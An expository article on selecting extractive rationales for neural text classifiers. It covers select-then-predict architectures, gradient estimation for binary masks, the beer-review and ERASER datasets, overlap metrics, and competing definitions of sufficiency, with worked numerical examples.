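# Selecting faithful and sufficient rationales for neural text classifiers, and how stable the selection is

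## What a rationale is and how a classifier can produce one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a product review. A rationale is a short subset of the text's words used to explain one such decision. For a beer review that a classifier has labelled positive on appearance, the rationale might be the half-dozen words about the beer's color. Researchers want rationales because the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, and a person can learn almost nothing about why a network labelled a review positive by inspecting its thousands or millions of learned numbers.

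Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that developers build a classifier by collecting a training set of correctly labelled texts and adjusting the numbers inside the program (its weights) until its outputs fit the labels. For each text, the classifier outputs a predicted probability for every category. The probabilities sum to 1, and the category with the highest one is the prediction. A loss function measures the misfit between output and label. This is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In their example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the review is in fact positive, and −log 0.30, or 1.2, if it is negative. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

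A network takes in a text as a sequence of tokens. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines tokens as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. In most work on rationales, a token is a word or a punctuation mark. A mask is a list with a zero or a one for each token, where a one means that the token belongs to the rationale. Applied to "nice color , bland taste", the mask 1 1 0 0 0 leaves "nice color". For a text X of l tokens and a mask M of the same length, the rationale is Z = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ is multiplication position by position.

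### Two tasks with one name

Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, trace rationales in language processing to 2007, when Zaidan and colleagues tried to make a classifier more accurate by giving it passages that human annotators had highlighted. Rationales were used for explanation later. Gurrapu and colleagues also distinguish extractive rationales, which consist of words from the text, from abstractive ones, which a language model generates as new text. A mask can produce only extractive rationales. "Extracting a rationale" can mean two quite different tasks.

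A post-hoc explanation identifies which words a prediction depended on, after the classifier has already been trained on full texts. The experiments in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) explain an ordinary classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language network. This classifier was trained on movie reviews and their labels, without human highlights. Another post-hoc method, LIME, repeatedly queries the classifier on altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Post-hoc methods leave the classifier unchanged, and their explanations of it can be wrong.

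The other job is to build a classifier that predicts only from words it has selected, so there is no earlier full-text prediction to explain. One network reads the whole text and selects the rationale, and a second network makes the prediction from the rationale alone. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the purpose as explaining the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of any particular model.

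Post-hoc explanations and select-then-predict systems need separate evaluation measures because they can select different words when a full-text classifier gets a review wrong. A good post-hoc explanation would identify the words that misled the classifier, while a select-then-predict system trained on true labels achieves a lower loss by selecting words that indicate the correct label. Some systems combine the two approaches. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) distinguishes joint training from pipelines such as FRESH (Jain and colleagues, 2020), which uses importance scores to select snippets and then trains an independent classifier on the snippets alone.

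### The selector and the predictor

According to Mendez Guzman and colleagues, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the first select-then-predict system, and most later designs are variations on it. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and chooses the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives the rationale and outputs the label. The names vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", while Mendez Guzman and colleagues use "encoder" for the selector.

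Lei and colleagues' selector is a recurrent network, one that processes a text word by word while carrying a memory along. It runs over the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. Drawing a zero or a one for each word according to these probabilities produces a mask. In the simpler version each draw is independent of the others, and in a second version every choice also depends on the choices already made for earlier words. No human highlights enter the training. The two networks learn together from the texts and their ratings, by minimizing a cost with three parts:

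cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

Squared error replaces cross-entropy here because the targets were star ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The λ₁ term keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term counts how often the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, so it penalizes scattered words more than a contiguous phrase. Training minimizes the expected loss over the masks that the selector might draw, which requires a special method of estimating gradients because each word is either selected or not.

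Lei and colleagues illustrate the aim with a review that gives a beer five stars for look and four for smell. It opens with remarks on style, describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish", and then discusses carbonation and aroma. For look, the rationale they want is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The mask is 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 over the eleven quoted words and zero everywhere else, so the predictor receives only the six selected words. Suppose it outputs 0.9. Five stars correspond to 1.0, so the squared error is 0.01. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, and one value they tried for λ₁ was 0.0003. With these values, the six words add 0.0018 and the two switches in the mask add 0.0012, for a total of 0.013.

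Other masks have a higher total cost. Selecting six isolated words would take twelve switches, bringing the total to 0.019 even if the prediction stayed as good. An average review has about 145 words, and keeping all of them would add 0.0435 for length alone. An empty mask has no penalties, but the predictor would have to output the same rating for every review, and an output of 0.7 would give a cost of 0.09 on this one. Minimizing the cost therefore favors a short phrase that is still enough to predict the rating.

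Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a selection from the text that suffices for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their training loss, however, compares the prediction made from the rationale with the reviewer's own rating, not with a full-text prediction. The two standards nearly coincide unless a full-text classifier would get the rating wrong.

The form now in common use, as Liu and colleagues describe it, keeps the architecture but changes the loss in two ways. Cross-entropy replaces the squared error because the labels are positive or negative. The length term becomes λ₁ × |share of words selected − s|, where s is a target such as 10%. This term penalizes a rationale that falls short of the target as much as one that overshoots by the same amount, so the researcher fixes the length in advance.

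### The reviews and the highlights

Most of this research has used beer reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky introduced them in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012), which tested whether a model could learn from ratings alone which sentences discuss which aspect of a beer. SNAP's *Web data* page at Stanford lists 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, written between 1998 and 2011, with separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. The page also carries a notice that the data is no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request. Copies still circulate, and the experiments in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) used a public, cleaned subset. Liu and colleagues tell users to ask the original authors for permission.

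The data are useful because each review rates several aspects separately, and a rationale for aroma should differ from one for appearance. But people who like a beer tend to like everything about it, so a selector could predict the appearance rating from praise of the smell. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between aspect ratings. To reduce it, they predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews where that prediction was least accurate, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because it stayed too closely tied to the overall score. Both versions of the data remain in use, and results are comparable only within the same version. Liu and colleagues use the cleaned version, while *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the original because it studies misleading correlations.

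Researchers must also choose how to turn star ratings into two classes. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) uses beer reviews from the site RateBeer and counts scores of 3 and above as positive and 2 and below as negative. Researchers often use hotel reviews from TripAdvisor as a second test, with location, service and cleanliness as the aspects. About 200 of these reviews per aspect have human highlights.

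Roughly a thousand of the beer reviews have human highlights, which mark the sentences that discuss each aspect but not the words that justify the rating. In the appearance set that Liu and colleagues use, 923 of the highlighted reviews are positive and 13 are negative, and the aroma and palate sets are nearly as uneven. We can therefore learn very little about rationales for negative reviews from a score on these highlights.

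The 2,000 movie reviews have finer highlights, at the level of phrases, and *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) uses them alongside the beer reviews in its experiments. The original annotators marked some of the evidence for each label without trying to mark all of it, so DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, commissioned fuller highlights for the test reviews. This raised the share of highlighted words from 7.2% to 31.4%. The difference matters for scoring because a selector that keeps 20% of a typical review could match the original highlights with at most about a third of the words it kept, however well it chose.

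ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in one format, all with human highlights. The texts range from single sentences to whole medical articles.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Texts (train / development / test) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 7,958 / 972 / 959 | 4,761 |
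| BoolQ | yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 6,363 / 1,491 / 2,817 | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 774 |
| FEVER | whether sources support or refute a claim | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer about a passage is true | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 | 303 |
| CoS-E | which answer to a commonsense question is right | 8,733 / 1,092 / 1,092 | 28 |
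| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 911,938 / 16,449 / 16,429 | 16 |

### Counting the overlap

Three metrics measure how closely a rationale matches human highlights. Precision (P) is the share of words in the rationale that people also highlighted. Recall (R) is the share of highlighted words that the rationale includes. Token F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

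Liu and colleagues print a beer review in which the human highlight for appearance is an eleven-word sentence about a yellow, almost orange beer with a thin head. Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small language model from Meta that they ran for comparison, selected the first seven words and left out the head. All seven are in the highlight, so precision is 1. Recall is 7/11, or 0.64, and F1 is 0.78. Had the model added three words from elsewhere in the review, precision would have dropped to 0.7 and F1 to 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a model from scoring well by selecting an entire review. Recall would be perfect, but highlights cover about 18.5% of the words in the appearance set, so precision would be near 0.185 and F1 near 0.31. An ordinary average would give 0.59.

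Lei and colleagues reported only precision, counting a selected word as correct if it was in a sentence about the right aspect. Their better selector reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, keeping between 7% and 14% of the text. A comparison model that ranked words by attention weights (the weights a network uses to average over its input) reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These 2016 figures are good evidence that the selector found the right part of the review, but weaker evidence that it chose the right words, since even "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence.

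Later runs of the same basic design gave less impressive results. Liu and colleagues trained it in 2025 with different networks and two-class labels. When it selected about 10% of the words, its precision on appearance was 69.3% and its recall 37.6%, for an F1 of 48.8%. When it selected about 20%, F1 rose to 72.1%. Much of that gain comes from selecting more words. Highlights cover 18.5% of the words, so even a perfect selector limited to 10% could recall only a little over half of the highlighted words. F1 scores are therefore worth comparing only between rationales of similar length.

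People do not agree perfectly with one another either. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority on the movie reviews and found an average F1 of 0.80. Their version of Lei and colleagues' system, trained without highlights, reached an F1 of 0.92 on the labels of those reviews, but its rationales scored a token F1 of only 0.32.

A rationale that overlaps little with human highlights may be a poor explanation or just one that people would not have chosen, and measuring overlap cannot distinguish the two. Four other questions help to assess it. The first is whether the rationale is sufficient, meaning that its words alone produce the prediction. The second is whether it matches the model, meaning that it yields the same label the model gives to the full text. The third is whether it is the real reason for the prediction, since the selector could instead be encoding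 the label, for example by keeping a full stop only in positive reviews. The fourth is whether the system would select the same words again if someone retrained it or reworded the text without changing its meaning.

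## Training a selector whose choices are all or nothing

Training a network requires a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. A selector that keeps or drops whole words does not supply one. Suppose it gives the word "amber" a selection probability of 0.60, and the random draw comes out as 1. If we raise the probability to 0.601 and repeat the draw with the same random number, the mask stays the same, so the predictor's input and the loss do too, and the slope is zero. Very occasionally, a small change in probability flips a draw and the loss jumps, but a jump has no usable slope either. The selector's weights therefore get no usable gradient, although the predictor's weights can still be trained as usual.

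The loss that Lei and colleagues minimize is an average over all the masks the selector might draw. This average changes smoothly with the selection probabilities, so in principle it could be used to train the selector despite its all-or-nothing choices. But computing it exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible mask. A text of l words has 2^l masks, or about 4 × 10^43 for a beer review of 145 words.

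### Sampling masks and weighting them by cost

Lei and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks. They use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992. For a mask z that the selector draws with probability p(z|x) from a text x, and selector weights θ, the formula is:

∂/∂θ E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) × ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The gradient of the average cost is the sum, over all masks, of cost(z) × ∂p(z|x)/∂θ. Because ∂p(z|x)/∂θ equals p(z|x) × ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ, this sum is the average of cost(z) × ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ over masks drawn from the selector, which a handful of draws can estimate. The cost enters only as a number, so there is no need to differentiate through the mask. For the predictor's weights, Lei and colleagues average the ordinary gradients over the same draws.

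Suppose the selector gives each word a score s and selects it independently with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The estimated gradient with respect to s is then cost × (z − p), where z is the word's entry in the mask.

Suppose the three-word text "it looks gorgeous" is labelled positive, and each word has a score of 0 and so a selection probability of 0.5. The predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 if the rationale includes "gorgeous" and 0.5 otherwise, and each selected word adds 0.05 to the cost. The selector draws the best mask, 0 0 1, which selects only "gorgeous". Its cost is −log 0.9 + 0.05, or 0.155, and the estimated gradient is 0.155 × (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), or (−0.078, −0.078, 0.078). When training subtracts this gradient with a step size of 1, the score of "gorgeous" falls to −0.078 and its selection probability to 0.48, so the best mask becomes less likely.

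If the selector had drawn 1 1 0, the cost would have been 0.793 and the gradient (0.397, 0.397, −0.397), and the update would have raised the probability of selecting "gorgeous" to 0.60. All the costs are positive, so every update makes the mask just drawn less likely, and the selector improves only because high-cost masks lose more probability than low-cost ones. The exact gradient over all eight masks is (0.0125, 0.0125, −0.134). For the word "it", the two draws gave estimates of −0.078 and 0.397, while the true value is 0.0125. The estimates vary this much because the cost of the whole mask multiplies every word's term, even when the word has almost no effect on that cost. In a full review, the same cost is used to adjust about 145 scores.

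A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually a running average of recent costs, from each cost. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 0.474, midway between the two costs above, both draws produce the same update, which raises the score of "gorgeous". The gain was less reliable in practice. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained selectors with and without a baseline from five random seeds (a seed fixes the starting weights and the random draws). On SST, a set of single sentences from movie reviews, the baseline raised the worst run's F1 on the labels from 0.71 to 0.76. On hotel reviews, it lowered the worst run's F1 from 0.62 to 0.34.

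### Replacing the draw with a smooth function

Another approach moves the randomness out of the selector. Training draws a random number g that does not depend on any weight, and computes the mask value m from g and the word's score s by a smooth formula. In the two-choice form of Gumbel-softmax, m = 1/(1 + e^(−(s + g)/τ)), where τ is the temperature. A small change in s now changes m, so ordinary gradients reach the selector. With s = 0 and g = 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 gives m = 0.69 and a temperature of 0.1 gives m = 0.98. At high temperatures, the predictor trains on partly masked words, which it will not receive in use. At low temperatures, the masks are nearly binary, but the slope of m with respect to s is close to zero for most draws.

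*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses this technique, combined with a "straight-through" shortcut in which the predictor receives a mask of zeros and ones, while the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as if its slope were 1. It controls the rationale's length by penalizing the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target. The shortcut biases the gradient, so even an average over unlimited draws would not equal the true gradient.

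Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted exact zeros and ones without that bias. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The selector outputs an a and a b for every word. A mask value then takes three steps:

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
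2. Stretch the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.057, which becomes a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1.076, which becomes exactly 1. About 16% of draws end at 0 and 21% at 1. The gradient of the prediction loss passes through the draws in between. Bastings and colleagues call this the HardKuma distribution.

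It also gives direct control of length. The probability that a word's mask value is exactly 0 has a simple formula in a and b, so the expected number of selected words can be computed without sampling and is a smooth function of the selector's weights. Lei and colleagues had to guess a penalty weight and check what length it produced, whereas Bastings and colleagues set the length and let training adjust the penalty weight, which rises while the expected rationale is too long and falls when it is too short. When they tried the same adjustment with REINFORCE, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

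Once trained, HardKuma makes no random draws. For each word, it checks whether 0, 1 or a value in between is most probable. It uses 0 or 1 if either is most probable, and otherwise uses an expected value, so a rationale can contain partly masked words.

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own version of Lei and colleagues' selector on the beer reviews, with rationales of equal length. HardKuma raised precision from 94.8% to 98.1% for look, from 95.1% to 96.8% for smell and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate. On the five-class version of SST, with about 40% of the words selected, accuracy was 45.8% for HardKuma and 42.2% for REINFORCE, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that read the full text.

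### Computing the best mask under a word limit

Guerreiro and Martins removed the random draw from training as well. Their system, SPECTRA, looks for the mask with the highest total score, subject to a limit B on the number of selected words:

maximize Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², with every zᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σ zᵢ ≤ B

The r term rewards adjacent words. The squared term makes training possible. Without it, the best mask would contain only zeros and ones and would stay the same until the scores changed enough to make it jump. For three words with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a limit of one word and no reward for adjacency, the solution with the squared term is (0, 0.3, 0.7). If the middle score rises to 0.6, the solution moves to (0, 0.35, 0.65). This gradual change provides a gradient for training, and the weakest word still gets exactly zero. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020)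 had shown how to compute such solutions and their gradients inside a network.

Guerreiro and Martins then compared the main methods over five seeds. The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax selectors tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins cut those selectors' rationales to a fixed length by taking the highest-scoring words. The table gives the mean of the five runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

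| Method | SST, F1 on labels | Hotel reviews, F1 on labels | Beer reviews, token F1 against human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
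| Sparse attention | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

Sparse attention is a simpler deterministic method that gives words weights summing to 1, many of them exactly zero. It predicts about as well as SPECTRA, so the accuracy seems to come more from avoiding random draws than from the word limit. However, sparse attention doesn't control how much text it selects. A variant that favors adjacent words kept from 3% to 98% of the text in the beer reviews, depending on the random seed.

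In HardKuma's last entry in the table, some seeds led it to select nothing, but its best run scored 0.90, well above SPECTRA's best. On hotel reviews, HardKuma also matched the human highlights better than SPECTRA, 0.52 against 0.37. SPECTRA's advantage is that we can expect a decent result from a single run.

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further. Its selector aims for exactly k words, with or without a reward for choosing adjacent ones. On the beer reviews, token F1 was 0.63 (0.49–0.70) with the reward and 0.42 (0.29–0.62) without it. The human highlights are whole sentences, so a preference for adjacent words raises the overlap almost automatically. The reward did not improve the predicted ratings, whose mean squared error was 0.020 with it and 0.017 without. Santos and colleagues also replaced the masked text given to the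 predictor with a single vector pooled from the selected words' vectors. If those vectors already contain information from neighboring words, the prediction can depend on words outside the rationale.

The simplest way to fix the length is top-k selection, which keeps the k words with the highest scores. A contiguous version keeps the run of k words with the highest total. Suppose the words of "nice color , bland taste" score 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. With k = 2, top-k selection keeps "nice" and "bland", and the contiguous version keeps "nice color". Both rules guarantee the length, but the selection still changes abruptly rather than smoothly, so joint training needs one of the gradient estimates above. Contiguous runs are easier to read but often lead to worse predictions. When Guerreiro and Martins applied the two rules to their REINFORCE selector, F1 on the labels of IMDB movie reviews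 was 0.84 for separate words and 0.65 for contiguous runs. Overlap with the sentence-level beer highlights was higher for contiguous runs, at 0.35 compared with 0.19 for separate words.

### Training the parts separately

Top-k selection becomes much more useful if nobody needs to train through it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built FRESH on this idea. It has three stages:

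1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the importance of each word.
2. Cut every text down to its k highest-scoring words, or to its best contiguous run of k words.
3. Train a new classifier on the cut texts alone.

All three stages use ordinary training or simple sorting, so there is no gradient to estimate. This setup also avoids interlocking, in which the selector and predictor adapt to each other's poor choices during training. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention weights as scores, both taken from BERT. The scores do not have to explain the original classifier correctly, because the explanation concerns the new one, which never sees the removed words. FRESH does not explain why the first stage gave the selected words high scores, or how the new classifier uses them.

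The figures below compare FRESH, using attention scores, with Lei and colleagues' joint training. Both used BERT and took the same share of the text by top-k selection. The figures are macro-F1 for label prediction (F1 computed for each class and then averaged), with the range over five seeds in parentheses. AGNews consists of short news items sorted by topic, and the Evidence Inference data here contain only abstracts.

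| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

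FRESH did clearly better than joint training on three datasets and marginally worse on the other two. The difference in spread across runs is more striking. On SST, joint training produced both the worst run and the best one, so it can produce good solutions but does not do so reliably. With contiguous passages on Evidence Inference, however, FRESH had the wider spread, from 0.59 to 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for joint training. These ranges describe only accuracy. Two runs can be equally accurate while selecting different words, so the stability of the selection has to be measured separately.

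Joint training also needed more preparation. Jain and colleagues ran 20 trials to find good penalty weights for length and contiguity, and had to repeat the search for each new target length. In many trials, the selector ended up choosing the whole document or nothing. FRESH has no such weights, but it requires training more than one model.

HardKuma did badly in the same experiments, with a macro-F1 of 0.59 on SST under top-k selection. That figure probably understates how well the method can perform, because Jain and colleagues used the default settings and cut its output to the top words. Guerreiro and Martins tuned HardKuma, applied its own rule for choosing words, and reached 0.80 on SST. They report that using this rule was critical.

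Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 movie reviews from the rationales, with three annotators per review. The majority answer was right for 92% of FRESH's contiguous passages and 88% of those from joint training. But it was right for 84% of randomly chosen passages of the same length, so the test separates the methods only weakly.

### When both parts are pretrained transformers

Most of the joint systems above use small recurrent networks. BERT is instead a transformer, a stack of layers that each update every token's vector with information from all the other tokens. Early attempts to select rationales with BERT were discouraging, although we might expect it to do better because it has already learned from a great deal of text. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) kept a recurrent network for HardKuma because BERT variants were no better, even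 after tuning.

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. On beer aroma, Lei and colleagues' design reached a token F1 of 41.8% with a one-layer GRU (a type of recurrent network), 44.9% with three layers and only 32.0% with BERT. More elaborate joint methods also scored lower with BERT than with the GRU.

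Their explanation is that the token vectors become too similar. In each layer of six pretrained models, they measured how much the token vectors within a text differ by adding up the variance along every dimension. The total was far lower in the final layer than in earlier ones, so a selector working from the final layer has to separate "caramel" from "the" using two very similar vectors.

Yuan and colleagues also counted how often BERT predicted the correct label when the rationale didn't visibly support it. In 48% of test texts, the label was correct although the rationale overlapped with at most a fifth of the human highlights and at least 30% of the rationale was punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions. The 30% threshold is low, since a reasonable rationale like "with a relatively brilliant finish" is 40% function words. When they raised the threshold to 50%, the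 share of texts fell to 12%.

PLMR divides a single pretrained model in two. In a 12-layer BERT, the first seven layers form the selector and the other five form the predictor, so the selection happens while the token vectors are still distinct. The last two selector layers each drop some tokens, using Gumbel-softmax, and a dropped token cannot return. The remaining tokens are the rationale. During training, the predictor also receives the full text, and an extra loss term penalizes rationales that give worse predictions than the full text does.

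When it selected about 10% of the words in short beer reviews, PLMR had a token F1 of 56.8% for appearance, 64.0% for aroma and 50.2% for palate. The basic design with BERT scored 25.2%, 32.0% and 29.7%. The best earlier BERT-based method in the comparison, from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, scored 39.0%, 49.1% and 38.1%. Most of PLMR's gain comes from the split and the pruning, since it still scored 55.0%, 59.5% and 47.1% when Yuan and colleagues removed the full-text training.

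PLMR's lead over the best GRU-based methods is smaller. On reviews of ordinary length with about 20% of the words selected, PLMR scored 89.0% against 82.6%, 81.9% against 72.8%, and 55.8% against 50.5%. At 30%, a GRU-based method was slightly ahead on appearance, with 73.4% to PLMR's 72.9%. Larger models made little difference. At 20%, PLMR scored 88.3% on appearance with a 24-layer BERT and 89.0% with a 12-layer one.

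PLMR's predictor may use information from outside the rationale, which needs checking before anyone treats these rationales as complete explanations. Yuan and colleagues write the predictor's input as the masked text, M ⊙ X. But the later layers of a transformer normally take the vectors produced by the earlier ones, and PLMR's pruning step applies the mask to those vectors. If the predictor receives them, every surviving token already contains information from the whole text, so a word outside the rationale can still affect the label. FRESH prevents this by running a separate classifier on the selected text alone.

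*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a mask value between 0 and 1 for every token and class. A single transformer takes the full text as input and outputs both the mask values and the class probabilities. It can be trained with ordinary gradients. But because the model predicts the label from the full text, a word with a low mask value can still influence the prediction.

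## Sufficiency: when a subset of words is enough

Lei and colleagues wanted a rationale alone to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. Researchers have since defined this idea precisely in several ways, and the definitions can give different results for the same words. Suppose a classifier reads "great cast, great script" and gives the positive label a probability of 0.95. Removing either "great" lowers the probability to 0.90, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. The other words and the comma have no effect, so the classifier also outputs 0.90 for the single word "great" and 0.50 for an empty text.

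### Four definitions

Most select-then-predict systems rely on mutual information. For a label Y and a rationale Z, it is:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or our uncertainty about it before reading anything. H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after we read the rationale. The dataset fixes H(Y), so the rationales with the highest mutual information are those with the lowest H(Y|Z). *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that H(Y|Z) equals the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor could reach on those rationales. Training a selector and a predictor to minimize cross-entropy therefore searches for high mutual information. This definition applies to a way of selecting words across a whole dataset, because a single text has no mutual information of its own. It also refers to the true label, so words that merely correlate with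 the label count in full, whether or not an existing classifier uses them.

The scores in ERASER, by contrast, apply to one text and one classifier. DeYoung and colleagues take the label that the classifier predicts for the full text x and track its probability p as words disappear. For a rationale r, with x∖r standing for the text without the rationale:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

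A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the classifier's output changes little when only the rationale is kept, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output changes a lot when the rationale is removed. Each "great" has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.05, so the output changes little whether the classifier is given only that word or everything except it.

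*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed threshold τ instead of a comparison with the full text. A sufficient input subset is a set of words that keeps the classifier's score at or above τ when all other words are masked, and no smaller set within it does the same. With τ = 0.85, the value used for beer aroma, each "great" is a sufficient input subset by itself, so the pair is not one. With τ = 0.92, only the pair qualifies.

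All of these definitions judge the rationale with the other words missing. A provably sufficient subset must fix the prediction whatever the other words are. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, write this condition for a subset S of a text x roughly as follows, where f is the predicted class:

f(words in S as in x, all other positions as in x̃) = f(x), for every allowed x̃

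Neither "great" is sufficient on its own if the classifier understands negation. If we keep only the second one, changing the other four words could produce "not a very great script". If we keep only the first, changing the others could produce "great it certainly is not". Even keeping both is insufficient if the classifier labels "great cast, great waste" negative.

The table compares the definitions on this review. The loss is the negative log probability of the positive label, which is what the text would add to the cross-entropy if the same classifier were the predictor.

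| Words kept | Loss | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Reaches τ = 0.85 | Fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 | no | no |
| One "great" | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes, minimal | no |
| Both | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | yes, not minimal | no |
| Whole text | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | yes, not minimal | yes |

The whole text is the best possible rationale by both ERASER scores, so they are only informative for rationales of limited and similar length.

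### Removing words one at a time

An exhaustive search for sufficient input subsets would have to try every subset of the text. Carter and colleagues use backward elimination instead:

1. Mask the word whose removal lowers the score least. Repeat until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored words are the first subset.
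3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat both steps on the remaining words, until those words together no longer reach τ.

In the example, the search masks "cast", "script" and the comma first because masking them doesn't lower the score. Masking either "great" then has the same effect on the score. If the search masks the first one next, it masks the second last and restores it first, and that word scores 0.90 by itself. The next round selects the other "great". The remaining "cast, script" scores only 0.50, so the search ends with two disjoint subsets.

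Elimination handles combinations of words better than building a subset up from nothing. In "not bad", neither word looks positive by itself, so a method that adds the single best word each time could miss the phrase. Because words interact, the score can also fall below τ and then recover when a misleading word is masked, so the procedure masks every word before it starts restoring them.

The procedure guarantees that removing any single word from a subset takes the score below τ. It doesn't check the removal of several words at once, so a subset may still contain a smaller one that reaches τ. The number of classifier runs grows with the square of the text's length. A 145-word beer review needs about 10,600 runs to find the first subset, although a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

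Carter and colleagues mask a word by replacing its vector with an average vector. Randomly sampled values changed predictions by about as much, but a vector of zeros changed them more, which suggests that zeros weren't a neutral input to the network.

They applied the method to a recurrent network that predicts beer ratings. When other methods, such as LIME, chose the same number of words, the selected words often failed to reach the threshold. Those methods needed considerably longer rationales to reach it. This comparison favors a procedure built around the threshold, but it does show that the importance of individual words is a poor guide to whether a group of them will be sufficient.

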